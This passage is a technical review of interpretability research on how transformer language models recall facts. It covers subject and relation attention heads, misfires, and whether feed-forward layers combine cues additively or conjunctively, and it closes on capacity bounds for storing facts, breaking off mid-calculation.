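| Feed-forward layers | Possible answers to the question | 30% | 483% | 207% |

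The shares cover all ten relations and exclude several components that lower the right answer's logit. For the last two columns, the team removed only each source's direct contribution to the logits, which limits self-repair by later components. How much each source matters varies a lot by relation. Removing the subject heads has little effect for sports, perhaps because seven of the ten strongest heads for that relation are mixed.

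These results fit the three conditions for additive recall, since the sources raise the scores of different wrong answers but their contributions to the right answer add up. The same three types of head appeared in GPT-2 XL, GPT-J and Pythia 6.9B.

### Misfires

Chughtai and colleagues found that subject heads promote facts about the subject even when the prompt is about a different relation, as we would expect if these heads respond to the subject alone. They call this a misfire. For example, when the prompt is "Michael Jordan is from the country of", a subject head still considerably raises the score of "basketball".

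Misfires usually do little harm because relation heads and feed-forward layers raise the scores of countries but not sports. "USA" therefore gets support from both the subject and the relation, while "basketball" gets it only from the subject.

Wrong answers that match only one cue can still rank high in the model's output. For the Eiffel Tower's country, Pythia 2.8B ranks "France" first, "Belgium" second and "Paris" third. Belgium matches only the relation, because it is a country, and Paris matches only the subject, because the tower is there. If a single lookup had used both cues, there would be no obvious reason for either word to rank so high.

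Some mistakes begin even earlier. One of the heads that extract countries promotes "Jordan" and "Nile" when it reads from Michael Jordan's name. It seems to respond to the surname as a country name, even though the model can identify the player.

Misfires are the best evidence against a strict AND gate at this step, because a head that needed both cues would not respond when the relation was country. They don't rule out a weaker interaction, since a head can respond weakly to the wrong relation and much more strongly to the right one. The head that promotes "basketball" attends strongly to Jordan's name whatever the relation, so its excess should be close to zero. But head 2 in layer 17 attends more to the name when the relation is country or city, which gives it a positive excess.

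Chughtai and colleagues found only a handful of heads like that one, all for countries, and consider the mechanism relatively unimportant. But they also found subject heads whose attention varied between relations in ways they could not interpret. Such variation produces an excess whether or not it can be explained. The evidence for additivity is therefore stronger for which words a subject head promotes than for how strongly it promotes them.

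### What attribution leaves open

Direct logit attribution cannot show by itself whether each contribution depends on both cues, since the contributions add up either way. The sorting rule has the same limitation, because it depends on which tokens a head reads from, not on what would happen if one cue changed.

To test whether relation heads depend on the subject, Chughtai and colleagues replaced the outputs of the five most important relation heads with outputs from a prompt that had the same relation but a different subject. For sports, this did not make the model worse on average. For countries, the probability of the right answer stayed about the same, but its lead over the other subject's answer shrank slightly. At least for these two relations, this is much better evidence than attribution alone that the heads work independently of the subject.

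They ran the same test on the feed-forward layers at the final position and again found no average loss for sports. For some other relations, changing the subject in these layers did affect the answer through later components, which the paper does not explain. The flat profile of the feed-forward layers is also a sum over many neurons, so it could hide neurons that respond to a particular subject and relation if their effects are small or partly cancel out.

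### Later tests of the separation

Experiments on newer models confirm that the final position represents the relation before it represents the answer. Agarwal (2026), in *Relation Before Entity*, tested four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on eight kinds of prompt, including capitals, languages and past tenses. He copied the final position's vector from one prompt into another at the same layer.

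In one version of the experiment, a vector from a prompt about the language of France was inserted into a prompt about the capital of France. If the model answered "French", the vector had changed the relation. In another version, the vector came from a prompt about the capital of Japan, and if the model answered "Tokyo", the vector had changed the subject. Vectors could reliably change the relation 10 to 16 layers before they could change the subject.

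The most informative test of whether the cues are separate changed the subject and relation at once. Agarwal inserted a vector from a prompt about the language of Japan into the prompt about the capital of France. At each model's best layer for this swap, the output was the language of the original country (here, French) in 79 to 86 per cent of cases, and the language of the other country in at most 11 per cent. So in the middle layers, the final position encodes the request for a language largely independently of the country in the prompt it came from.

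This supports the order of events that Geva and colleagues described, but it is consistent with both selection and addition. The model would predict "French" if the request made heads read France's language from the subject, or if the request raised the scores of all languages while subject heads raised the scores of everything French.

*Paths Not Taken* (2025) reports that the heads most critical for naming a book's language differ from those most critical for classifying an animal. This difference could reflect selection, but additive recall predicts it too, because a head that always promotes languages can help only if the answer is a language.

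*Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models* (Popovič and Färber, 2026) uses linear probes to tell five relations apart. The probes were right about 90 per cent of the time when they used everything that each attention head contributed just before the answer. When they used only the part of those contributions that came from the last token of the subject, accuracy fell to about 65 per cent. Most of the information about the relation therefore comes from other tokens, as the additive account suggests, but 65 per cent is still far above the 20 per cent expected by chance.

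The heads may have extracted different information from the subject depending on the relation. But Popovič and Färber gave the model the whole sentence first, with the names blanked out, so the relation was already available when the model processed the subject. Some subjects also suggest certain relations by themselves, since a person can have a child and a river can't.

Niwa and colleagues changed either the relation or the year in a prompt, then compared how attention to the last subject token was distributed across the heads of each layer. Changing the relation altered the distribution far more than changing the year did. They also identified the 10% of heads whose attention to the subject was most sensitive to the relation. When they removed what these heads read from the subject, the model no longer answered some prompts correctly.

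Under the formula for a single head, such changes in attention make the cues interact. This partly corrects the additive picture, in which relation-dependent attention plays only a small part. The size of the correction is uncertain, because we can't tell from the size of a shift in attention how much it changes the answer's logit. Some of the shift may also come from the prompt's last word, which can change with the relation but not with the year.

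Niwa and colleagues report that the year affects the answer both through the subject's vector and through direct attention from the final position, and that the contributions of these two routes add up. This does not imply that the contributions of the year and the name add up, since the route through the subject already combines these two cues.

### Relation tokens that carry the subject

The clearest exception to the independence of relation heads comes from a larger model, Pythia 6.9B, in which Chughtai and colleagues found that relation heads often favoured the right answer. For example, head 6 in layer 26 attends only to the relation, yet it promotes "basketball" if the prompt is about Michael Jordan and "soccer" if it is about David Beckham.

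They suspected that an earlier head had already copied facts about the player to the word "sport", where the relation head read them. To test this, they blocked all attention from the relation's tokens to the subject's. The relation head then promoted the same set of sports for every player.

Some of this copying also occurs in Pythia 2.8B, where it affects mixed heads. In a prompt about the country of the Colosseum, one head ranked "Italy" first based on the relation's tokens. When the team stopped most of those tokens from attending to the subject, "Italy" fell to 78th place.

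A relation token may carry information about the subject, so labelling a head by the tokens it reads from can be misleading. Chughtai and colleagues expect larger models to use more sophisticated circuits in general. Copying subject information to the relation token also means that the input to feed-forward layers at "sport" can contain both the player and the request for a sport, unlike their input at "Jordan".

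## Feed-forward steps that use subject and relation together

Feed-forward layers at the last word of "Michael Jordan plays the sport of" can use both the player and the request for a sport. Chughtai and colleagues found that these layers, taken together, mostly promote all possible answers to the question, but their combined effect could hide smaller effects that depend on both the player and the request.

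Several studies describe feed-forward steps that seem to use both the subject and the relation. If the layer writes the same vector for Michael Jordan as for Roger Federer when the relation is the same, it is responding only to the relation. If the vector changes, the lookup is conjunctive only if the change also depends on the relation.

### One vector for every country?

Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Language Models Implement Simple Word2Vec-style Vector Arithmetic*, asked GPT-2 Medium, a 24-layer model, for the capital of Poland after a solved example about another country. They applied the logit lens at the final position and found that the top token was "Poland" in layers 15 to 18 and "Warsaw" from layer 19. They compare this switch from country to capital to a function, get_capital, which takes a country and returns a city. The output of a feed-forward layer usually causes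 the switch.

This looks like a conjunctive lookup, because the answer depends on both the country and the request for a capital. To see what the layer contributes, Merullo and colleagues saved its output from the Poland prompt and inserted it into a run on "table mug free China table mug free China table mug free". Nothing in this text suggests capitals, and the model would normally continue it with "China". When they replaced the feed-forward outputs of the last six layers with the saved vector, the top token became "Beijing".

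They repeated this with other countries, using a dataset of 248 countries and territories. The right capital became the top token in 21.3 per cent of cases, and its typical rank improved from about 10th to 3rd. The vector had no real effect in about 37 per cent of cases.

A vector taken from a prompt about Poland can produce "Beijing" because the vector it is added to already contains information about China. Write $x$ for the residual stream, $o$ for the inserted vector and $u_y$ for the unembedding vector of a candidate answer $y$. Leaving aside later attention layers and the final rescaling, the logit of $y$ is

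$$u_y \cdot (x + o) = u_y \cdot x + u_y \cdot o$$

The second term is the same whichever country the prompt mentions. Suppose that it adds 4 to every capital and subtracts 4 from every country:

| Candidate | Logit before, in a prompt about China | Change | Logit after |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 10 | −4 | 6 |
| Beijing | 7 | +4 | 11 |
| Poland | 3 | −4 | −1 |
| Warsaw | 2 | +4 | 6 |

"Beijing" ends up with the highest score because it already scored higher than the other capitals. The inserted vector therefore has the same effect as a relation head, and the result is a sum, although it looks like a function applied to China. Older word-embedding models had the same regularity, with the step from the vector for "Poland" to the one for "Warsaw" resembling the step from "China" to "Beijing".

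The mechanism also seems to be limited to some relations. When Merullo and colleagues asked the model for a country's language or a person's nationality, the subject did not become the model's top prediction before the answer did. They conclude that the model uses this kind of arithmetic only for one-to-one relations, such as countries and capitals. Many athletes share a sport, so the mechanism probably doesn't explain how a model completes the sentence about Michael Jordan.

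The experiment also does not show whether the layer normally writes the same vector for every country or slightly different ones. For China, for example, the vector might contain something about Beijing. Merullo and colleagues suggest that many of the failures involve countries the model knows little about, but failures would also occur if the inserted vector lacked a part specific to each country.

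In *Interpreting Key Mechanisms of Factual Recall in Transformer-Based Language Models*, Lv, Chen and Zhang (2024) tried to separate the fixed part from the rest. They ran the 12-layer GPT-2 small on 15 countries in 15 sentence templates, such as "As we all know, the capital of X is". Two attention heads copy the country to the final position. One of them, in layer 9, also does part of the lookup, since it can turn some countries' plain embeddings into their capitals. The capital first becomes more probable than the country after the feed-forward step in layer 10.

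Lv and colleagues approximated the output of each feed-forward layer by

$$\tilde{m} = b + \sum_h w_h\, a_h + w_r\, r$$

where $a_h$ is what head $h$ in the same layer wrote, and $r$ is the residual stream before the layer. The weights $w$ are single numbers, and $b$ is a vector. They fitted the weights and $b$ for each layer across all the prompts. The country can therefore affect the approximation only through $a_h$ and $r$, which the formula scales up or down, while $b$ is the same for all 15 countries.

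In layer 10, the fixed vector $b$ accounts for the switch from country to capital. The team found that, within the plane containing the unembedding vectors of a country and its capital, $b$ pointed almost exactly from the country towards the capital, with a cosine similarity of 0.946, compared with 0.361 for the layer's whole output. The similarity was almost the same (0.944) when the country came before the word "capital" in the prompt. They found similar directions in GPT-2 Large and Llama-2-7B. In OPT-1.3B, however, the fixed vector in one layer pushed a prompt about England towards the word "not" and hardly at all towards "London".

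On this account, the layer adds a fixed vector and rescales what is already there, without looking up the country and relation together. But the fit could have missed such a lookup. Lv and colleagues report errors of about 1 per cent, apparently by dividing the typical error in one entry of the vector by the length of the whole vector. If so, since GPT-2 small's vectors have 768 entries, the approximation misses layer 10's output by about 27 per cent of its length. That error could include a response to a particular combination of country and relation.

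The remainder doesn't seem to matter much for the right capital's logit. When the team replaced the feed-forward outputs with the approximations, the average logit of the right capital changed by only 0.07. This doesn't show whether the right capital kept its lead over the other capitals.

A larger problem is that each fit covers only one relation. Suppose that an attention head writes $a_1$ for France and $a_0$ for another country, and that a feed-forward layer multiplies this by $w_1$ when the question is about capitals and by $w_0$ when it is about languages. The non-linear excess is then

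$$(w_1 - w_0)(a_1 - a_0)$$

This has the same form as the excess of an attention head whose attention to the subject depends on the relation. The layer looks perfectly linear within each relation, but it still combines the cues, because the relation determines how much the layer amplifies the country. Lv and colleagues also fitted weights for a task about products and their developers, but the subjects were different, so comparing the two sets of weights cannot show whether the amplification depends on the relation.

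### Neurons that follow the relation

If feed-forward layers store relations separately from subjects, a relation might be editable in the way that ROME edits facts about a subject. Li, Chen and Wang (2024) made an early attempt in *Trace and Edit Relation Associations in GPT*. They adapted causal tracing to prompts where the model has to name the relation between two things in a given sentence, such as an airport and Manchester. They then applied ROME's edit to layer 5, using the word "relation" as the subject, to replace the right answer with a wrong one.

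The edit almost always worked on the original wording, but hardly at all on paraphrases. On paraphrases, the new answer was more probable than the old one in 41.07 per cent of cases, compared with 40.71 per cent for an edit in ROME's usual layer and 39.29 per cent without any edit. In a test set of 560 items, that is two more than with the usual layer and ten more than with no edit. This may be because a paraphrase might not contain the word "relation" and so might not produce the same key. The task also supplied the sentence that expressed the relation, so it tested reading more than recall. The study is therefore weak evidence that layer 5 stores relations.

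Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) provide better evidence, in *On Relation-Specific Neurons in Large Language Models*, that some neurons respond to the relation regardless of the subject. They studied 12 relations in the 7B and 13B versions of Llama-2, with prompts such as "The CEO of NVIDIA is? Answer:". They set aside 50 facts per relation for testing. Of the prompts for the remaining facts, they kept those that the model answered correctly and mixed them with four times as many prompts about other relations.

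They then scored each neuron by how well its activity, averaged over all the tokens of a prompt, separated the target relation from the others. They counted the 3,000 highest-scoring neurons as specific to that relation. This is about 0.4 per cent of the feed-forward neurons in the 7B model, under a broad definition that counts every output of a layer's three weight matrices as a neuron. Most of the 3,000 were in the middle layers.

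Setting these neurons to zero clearly lowered accuracy for most relations, including on the 50 test facts, which shared no subjects with the facts used to find the neurons. Setting 3,000 random neurons to zero made little difference. So at least part of the effect comes from the relation, independently of any particular subject.

Removing the neurons for one relation often reduced accuracy on other relations too. Removing the neurons for a person's sport greatly reduced accuracy on a player's position, but removing the neurons for position did not have the same effect on sport. Liu and colleagues suggest that the model must identify the sport before it can work out the position. Removing the neurons for a star's constellation made the models worse at naming a landmark's continent, perhaps because both relations involve location.

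In other cases, removing one relation's neurons improved accuracy on another. This happened more in the 7B model, and the two models differed in which removals helped and which hurt. Some sets of neurons clearly overlap more than they would by chance. For example, in the 7B model, the relations for a person's occupation and sporting position share 297 of their 3,000 neurons, whereas two random sets would share about 11.

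After a relation's neurons were removed, the models almost always still answered some questions about it correctly. Additive recall predicts this result too, so it does not show that the neurons also depend on the subject. Suppose that "basketball" initially leads "Chicago" by 5 logits for one player and by 2 for another, and that the neurons add 3 logits to every sport. Removing them cuts the leads to 2 and −1, so the model still names the first player's sport correctly but answers "Chicago" for the second. The answers differ only because the initial leads were different.

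The search would also have missed most conjunctive neurons. A neuron that responds only when a prompt both mentions Michael Jordan and asks for a sport would not activate on nearly every other prompt about sports, so it would get a low score. The study is good evidence that neurons can respond to a relation across subjects, but it provides little evidence on whether other neurons need both cues.

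Popovič and Färber compared how accurately a probe could identify the relation before and after a feed-forward layer. When the probe had the contributions of all the attention heads, the layer made no useful difference. In LLaMA-3.1 8B, accuracy was 91 per cent before the layer and 90 per cent after. The layer seemed to help when the probe had only what the heads had read from the last subject token. Accuracy then rose from 65 to 72 per cent in this model and by a similar amount in the three others.

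The rise could come from the method, so it doesn't establish that the layer combines the subject with the relation. In these gated layers, each neuron multiplies two numbers, one of which is the gate. To follow one head's contribution through the layer, Popovič and Färber kept the gate at its value from the full run, in which the layer had also received information about the relation. Multiplying the subject's contribution by that gate can therefore add information about the relation to the result, even if the model doesn't use the product. They also ran no intervention that could show whether the model uses it.

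*Knowledge Localization* (2024) reports that many facts use different neurons depending on how someone asks for them, although the search for knowledge neurons had assumed that each fact always uses the same ones. It proposes query localization, in which neurons are linked to the query instead of the fact and the model selects among them dynamically. A method built on this idea improved the erasure of facts from LLaMA3-8B by 8 and 9 per cent over two baselines.

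Although a query contains both a subject and a relation, finding different neurons for different queries does not establish conjunctive lookup. Two ways of asking for Michael Jordan's sport contain the same subject and relation, so if they involve different neurons, the difference must come from the wording. If the neurons change when the question changes from Jordan's sport to his birthplace, one group could still be responding to the relation while another responds to Jordan. Better erasure shows that grouping neurons by query is useful for editing, but it would be useful whether neurons respond to the subject and relation together or separately.

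### When earlier answers are also cues

A request for several answers adds another cue, because the model has to avoid repeating itself. In *Promote, Suppress, Iterate*, Yan and Jia (2025) asked Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct for three songs by an artist, three cities in a country or three films with an actor, using prompts such as "List three songs performed by Ed Sheeran:". They analysed only the cases in which all three answers were correct, which left between 116 and 1,285 cases for each combination of model and topic.

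In the middle layers, attention mainly copies the subject to the final position. The logit lens showed that feed-forward layers there then promote all three songs at every step, including any already given. From about layer 28 of 32, attention lowers the scores of songs already given, and feed-forward layers strengthen this effect.

To find out which tokens the feed-forward layers rely on, Yan and Jia used a form of attention knockout. They set the attention from the final position to a chosen group of tokens to zero, in every head and every layer. They then compared each feed-forward layer's normal output $m$ with its output $m'$ under the knockout:

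$$\Delta_y = u_y \cdot m - u_y \cdot m'$$

The calculation also includes the model's final normalisation, which the formula leaves out. A positive $\Delta_y$ means the layer raises the score of token $y$ more when the chosen tokens are available.

The difference for the subject's tokens was positive for all the answers from the middle layers onwards, so the feed-forward layers use the artist's name to promote the songs. The difference for an earlier answer's tokens was negative for that same answer in late layers, which is consistent with the model suppressing repeats. It was positive for answers the model had not yet given, so the first song also helps the feed-forward layers promote the second and third, though less than the artist's name does.

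These layers depend on both the artist and the earlier songs, but each could contribute separately and produce the same pattern. Suppose the artist adds 5 to the scores of all three songs, and "Shape of You" adds 1 to the scores of the other two and subtracts 8 from its own. The model then avoids repeating the song even though no component responds to the two cues together.

The knockout gives three of the four measurements needed to test this: the normal output, the output without the subject, and the output without the earlier answers. Calculating an excess would also require the output with both blocked. Even then, the cues would not be cleanly separated, because the tokens of "Shape of You" come after "Ed Sheeran" and can attend to the name. Blocking them may therefore also remove information about the artist. Yan and Jia suggest that the model may reuse work it did for earlier answers.

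Other parts of the model may also compensate. When Yan and Jia blocked the final position's attention to itself, late feed-forward layers promoted the answers more strongly than usual. Yan and Jia also acknowledge that they cannot easily tell with their methods whether a layer recalls a fact or amplifies one that an earlier layer recalled.

Yan and Jia also found that attention heads that often promote one of the relevant tokens tend to suppress one often too, and they suggest that recall and suppression may not be independent. This correlation doesn't show an interaction, in which a head's response to the artist would change with the songs already given. They counted a head as promoting or suppressing a token when its effect was unusually large for its layer, so heads with large outputs would tend to do both.

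### Swapping the subject and the relation

A more direct test would change the subject and the relation independently. Take the prompts "The capital of France is", "The language of France is" and the same two prompts about Japan. They all end in the same word, so a difference at the final position cannot come from the last token. For each feed-forward layer, an experimenter would record the output $m$ at "is" and calculate the excess in its direct contribution to "Paris":

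$$E = u_{\text{Paris}} \cdot \big(m_{\text{France, capital}} - m_{\text{France, language}} - m_{\text{Japan, capital}} + m_{\text{Japan, language}}\big)$$

Three imaginary layers show what the result would mean:

| What the layer promotes | France, capital | France, language | Japan, capital | Japan, language | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All capitals, if the question asks for one | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
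| The same, plus everything French if the subject is France | 3 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| "Paris", only for the capital of France | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |

The layer in the middle row contributes more to "Paris" for France than for Japan, but the difference is the same for both relations, so its excess is zero.

With real models, the experiment would need many subjects and relations, including many-to-one relations such as an athlete's sport. It should also include prompts that name the subject before the relation, so that the lookup at the subject's position cannot use the relation.

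To check that the layer itself had combined the cues, the experimenter could give it an artificial input without any excess:

$$x_{\text{France, language}} + x_{\text{Japan, capital}} - x_{\text{Japan, language}}$$

This artificial vector is what the input for the capital of France would be if the cues had only added up. If the excess remains when the vector replaces the real input, the layer must have produced it. The vector might be unlike anything the model normally processes, so it would be sensible to also compare the excess before and after each neuron's non-linearity.

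The experimenter would also have to show that the model depends on the joint response. For the capital of France, one could replace the layer's output with the sum predicted from the other three prompts. If the model then no longer ranks "Paris" above the other candidates, additive contributions from that layer are not enough. A positive excess in some layer would not be surprising, because a relation-gated selector has been found in small trained models, and the traced circuit for the Dallas question appears to combine "Texas" with a request for a capital.

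None of the studies discussed so far includes this experiment in full. Google DeepMind's team measured the excess only for first names and surnames. Chughtai and colleagues changed only the subject when they tested the feed-forward layers. Agarwal swapped both cues but did not separate the effect of these layers from that of attention.

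## How many cue combinations a feed-forward layer can store

A model that has to look up facts by subject and relation together would quickly run out of neurons if it used a separate one for each combination. With 10,000 subjects and 10 relations, there are 100,000 facts, and each answer might be one of 10,000 objects. One neuron per fact would require 100,000 neurons, about twice as many as the five Pythia layers from the athlete study have in total.

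This design also wastes parameters. If the residual stream has 1,000 dimensions, each neuron has 1,000 input weights and 1,000 output weights, so each fact uses 2,000 parameters. Picking one object out of 10,000 takes only $\log_2 10{,}000 \approx 13.3$ bits. *Constructing Efficient Fact-Storing MLPs for Transformers* (Dugan, Garcia and colleagues, 2025) proves that if each parameter holds a constant number of bits, storing $F$ facts with $V$ possible objects takes at least on the order of $F \log V$ parameters.

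### A lookup table on summed cues

The simplest design to analyse doesn't need a smaller layer, but it shows exactly how a layer can look up the sum of two embeddings. Huang, Nichani and colleagues (2026) built it in *Fine-Tuning Dynamics of In-Context Factual Recall in Transformers* to study prompts that show a few subjects with their answers and leave the model to infer the relation. All embeddings are unit vectors at right angles to one another, and each neuron squares its input.

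The table has three neurons for each subject-object pair. For France and Paris, the first neuron has input weights for "France" and for every relation that links the two, here "capital", and outputs "Paris". The second takes "France" and "Paris" as input and outputs the relation. The third takes "Paris" and the relation as input and outputs "France". Given any two parts of the fact, the layer can therefore output the third.

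When the input is "France" plus "capital", the neurons that write an object respond as follows:

| Neuron for | Input weights | Match | Squared | Object it writes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| France and Paris | France, capital | 2 | 4 | Paris |
| France and Tokyo | France | 1 | 1 | Tokyo |
| Japan and Tokyo | Japan, capital | 1 | 1 | Tokyo |
| Japan and Paris | Japan | 0 | 0 | Paris |

Paris scores 4 and Tokyo scores 2. (The published proof gives the wrong objects a score of 1 because it omits the neuron that matches only the relation, but Paris scores highest either way.) Without the square, both cities would score 2. The neuron for France and Paris outputs 4 when both cues are present, 1 when only one is and 0 when neither is, so its non-linear excess is 2 and the lookup is conjunctive.

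For 10,000 subjects and 10,000 objects, this table needs 300 million neurons, because it includes pairs such as France and Tokyo that no relation links. Leaving out those pairs and keeping only the neurons that write objects reduces the number to at most 100,000, or one per fact again. Keeping the embeddings at right angles also requires at least 20,010 dimensions. Huang and colleagues point out that overlapping embeddings would allow a much smaller layer, but they chose the table for its simplicity.

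### Letting facts share weights

Nichani, Lee and Bietti (2024), in *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories*, showed how much more a linear associative memory can store when its keys overlap. With $d$ dimensions, it can store only $d$ facts if the keys are at right angles to each other, but about $d^2$, apart from logarithmic factors, if the keys and values point in random directions. A memory with 1,000 dimensions could therefore hold up to about a million facts instead of a thousand. This is possible because the output only has to match the right value better than any other value, not equal it.

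The linear result assumes that no two keys share a value. If many do, the capacity can fall to about $d$, which would be a problem for storing athletes' sports, since many athletes play the same one. A feed-forward layer with $m$ neurons doesn't need this assumption and can store about $md$ facts, again ignoring logarithmic factors. When Nichani and colleagues trained small linear and feed-forward memories, the number of parameters needed for $N$ associations grew in proportion to $N \log N$.

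Their feed-forward construction has random input weights and output weights chosen so that, for a key $e_x$, the layer approximately computes

$$\sum_{x'} u_{f(x')}\,(e_x \cdot e_{x'})^k$$

where $u_{f(x')}$ is the value stored for key $x'$. The power $k$ weakens partial matches, which matters when a key is the sum of a subject and a relation. Two such keys that share one cue match by about a half. Suppose that 3,000 of the 10,000 subjects play football and the model has to recall that another subject plays a rare sport. With $k = 2$, each football player's entry contributes $\tfrac{1}{4}$ because it shares the relation, so football gets 750 while the subject's own entry contributes only 1. With $k = 12$, football gets about 0.7. A sharper non-linearity therefore protects the lookup from a mass of facts that share only one cue, although a trained layer could also learn output weights that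 cancel some of them.

Nichani and colleagues also proved that a one-layer transformer can store every combination of subject and relation if either its attention parameters or its feed-forward parameters grow roughly in proportion to the number of facts. We therefore cannot tell from capacity alone which part of a model holds the facts. The proof assumes random embeddings and a separate set of possible answers for each relation, so the same city could not be the answer to both a question about someone's birthplace and one about a capital. They also analysed how a simplified version of the model trains, and found a stage in which it predicted answers from the relation alone.

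The guarantee for the feed-forward layer describes growth better than actual size. Dugan and colleagues calculate that the guarantee exceeds the lower limit by a factor of $\log^{11} V$, where $V$ is the number of objects. With natural logarithms, this factor is about 40 billion for 10,000 objects.

Their own design comes much closer to the limit. One part of the layer turns each key into a short code for the right object, and another expands this code into a vector that the model can decode. The first part uses gated neurons, which multiply two readings of the input. Suppose for simplicity that every subject and every relation has its own input dimension. A version of their construction for this case uses one neuron per relation:

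$$\sum_r \text{ReLU}(x_r)\,(A_r \cdot x)$$

If the input is France and capital, only the "capital" neuron's gate is open. Its row $A_{\text{capital}}$ holds one number for each country, so the output is the number for France. Ten neurons can therefore store a number for each of the 100,000 combinations. Fourteen binary digits are enough to distinguish 10,000 objects, so 140 neurons, ten for each digit, can write a complete code for every answer. The information is stored in the weights, of which each neuron has more than 10,000. All 140 neurons are conjunctive, but none is specific to a single fact.

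When embeddings do not give every subject its own dimension, as in real models, Dugan and colleagues choose the gates at random and solve a system of linear equations for the remaining weights. A solution exists for almost any set of keys if the number of neurons times the number of dimensions is at least the number of keys. In a stream with 1,000 dimensions, 100 neurons can therefore store one number for each of the 100,000 facts. Storing a code of 100 numbers for each fact would take 10,000 neurons, a tenth as many as one neuron per fact. The length of the code depends on how easily the model can tell the object vectors apart. If they are reasonably distinct, the total parameter count grows as $F \log V$, in line with the lower limit.

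The general theorem covers "almost any set of keys", but this may exclude the keys that matter most here. The sums for France's capital and Japan's language add up to the same vector as the sums for France's language and Japan's capital. Random keys would not have this regularity, which underlies the four-name problem. The one-hot example shows that a gated layer can handle keys that do, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

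### When stored facts interfere

The gated layer that Garcia and colleagues constructed, with random input weights and a squared match, also reaches the limit, at about $F \log F$ parameters for $F$ facts with as many objects. They studied the decoding margin, the right answer's score minus the score of a competitor. For keys and values spread evenly in all directions, the smallest margin is at least

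$$1 - C\sqrt{\frac{F \log F}{md}}$$

where $C$ is a constant. The 1 is the contribution of the right entry. The other term is cross-talk from all the other entries, whose contributions are small and point in different directions, so they partly cancel out. Doubling the number of facts requires slightly more than twice as many parameters to keep the same margin.

A positive margin is enough for recall if the layer receives the exact key, but in a transformer, attention also mixes in traces of other tokens. When Garcia and colleagues put fact-storing layers into a one-layer transformer, recall remained unreliable until the margin was clearly above zero. The noise from attention increased with the number of irrelevant tokens. *MLPs are Hebbian Memories*, a summary of this work by Garcia, Liu and colleagues, gives the tolerable error in the key as $\sqrt{d/(F \log F)}$. For 100,000 facts in 1,000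 dimensions, this is about 3 per cent of the key's length. This is a worst-case guarantee that omits constants, but it suggests that a layer storing many facts needs to receive both cues with little noise.

Uneven embeddings make the cross-talk worse. Garcia and colleagues derive penalties for keys that are close together, for values that are close together, and for facts with similar keys whose values are also easily confused. The first penalty applies to summed cues because many facts share a cue. In the running example, each fact shares its subject with 9 others and its relation with 9,999. The bound for evenly spread keys is therefore probably too optimistic for joint lookup on a plain sum.

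Their best construction needed about 6 to 10 times as many parameters as layers trained on the same facts, even when the embeddings were evenly spread. So training seems to produce a more compact arrangement than any of these formulas.

### Storing the facts in the subject's vector

A feed-forward layer can be much smaller if it doesn't have to store the facts. *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2026) proposed a design in which the subject's embedding already contains all its attributes, one for each relation. Michael Jordan's embedding would hold a code for basketball in one block of dimensions and a code for Chicago in another. The feed-forward layer uses the relation to select which block to pass on.

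If the codes consist of zeros and ones, an AND neuron can do this. Its inputs are one digit of Jordan's sport code and a signal that the question is about a sport. It outputs the digit if the signal is on and zero otherwise. With ten relations and 14 digits per code, 140 such neurons are enough for all 10,000 subjects. The earlier gated example also used 140 neurons, but its table of codes was in the layer's weights, while here the table is in the embeddings.

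Ravfogel and colleagues prove that $6R \log N + 1$ dimensions are enough for $N$ subjects and $R$ relations, with a feed-forward width that also grows as $R \log N$. For 10,000 subjects and 10 relations, that is about 554 dimensions with natural logarithms or 798 with base 2. Unlike the proof by Nichani and colleagues, theirs allows relations to share answers. The model still has to store the facts, and an embedding table with 10,000 rows of 554 numbers has about 5.5 million entries, so the saving is only in the part of the network that does the computation.

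Their theorem also has a version without a feed-forward layer, in which $R$ attention heads select the attribute. These heads resemble the extraction heads in earlier experiments, so a subject vector that contains many attributes is not by itself evidence that a feed-forward layer selects among them.

### Do trained models learn a selector?

Ravfogel and colleagues trained one-layer transformers on 4,096 subjects with 2 to 16 relations, each of which matched subjects to answers at random. With trainable embeddings, 128 dimensions were enough for perfect recall at every number of relations tested. When the subject embeddings were fixed at random values, 16 relations required at least 512 dimensions. In further experiments with eight relations, the number of dimensions needed grew only logarithmically with the number of subjects when the embeddings were trainable. With fixed embeddings, it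 grew roughly in proportion to the number of subjects or to the square root of that number.

The trained embeddings also had the predicted structure. For each relation, a linear map fitted to some subjects' embeddings could give the right answers for other subjects. With fixed random embeddings, the same method did no better than chance.

The counterfactual test checked whether the model used this structure. The team made the smallest change to a subject's internal vector that replaced its attribute for one relation with a different attribute. If the feed-forward layer selects an attribute from the vector, the answer for that relation should change and the others should stay the same. This happened in models with enough capacity, at least when the team restricted the change to the main directions found with the linear maps.

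In another test, the team froze the feed-forward layer and made up new facts. They calculated subject embeddings that encoded these facts, without training the model on them. The model then answered many questions about the new facts correctly, which it could not have done if the layer had memorised particular combinations of subject and relation. Other one-layer transformers store their facts in the feed-forward layer instead. Garcia and colleagues trained one with a ready-made fact-storing layer on books and their authors. They could then change the facts by replacing that layer, without further training. Where a model stores facts evidently depends on which of its parts can learn.

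A selector's neurons have a positive excess because they respond to an attribute and a relation together, but they contain no fact about Michael Jordan. The experiment proposed earlier, which swaps subject and relation independently, would therefore show an excess whether the layer stored the fact or only selected it.

In undersized models, with 16 relations and only 24 to 48 dimensions, 78 to 84 per cent of the errors were answers that would have been correct for a different relation of the same subject, compared with 0.37 per cent expected by chance. The vector was too small to keep the attributes separate, so the layer retrieved a mixture. In models with fixed embeddings and similar accuracy, 39 per cent of errors were of this kind, compared with 84 per cent. Pythia made the same kind of mistake when it ranked "Paris" third for the Eiffel Tower's country, although additive subject heads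 also explain it.

### Making every pair readable

A layer can make combinations of features readable without storing anything about them. In the universal AND result, $m$ features are each either active or inactive, with only a few active at once. One layer with far fewer neurons than there are pairs can make the AND of every pair linearly readable, which means that for each pair, some fixed weighted sum of the neurons is close to 1 if both features are active and close to 0 otherwise.

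A layer with random input weights is enough to compute ANDs of feature pairs. Suppose each neuron has a bias of −1 and an input weight from each feature that is 1 with probability $p$ and 0 otherwise. The layer's value for "Michael Jordan AND sport" is then the average of all the neurons that have a weight of 1 from both features. Each of those neurons works as an AND gate for the pair as long as no other features are active.

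With 10,000 subjects and 10 relations, there are about 50 million pairs of features. If $p$ is 0.05 and the layer has 40,000 neurons, each pair shares about 100 of them. Other active features interfere because some of those neurons have a weight from them too. On average, the reading is:

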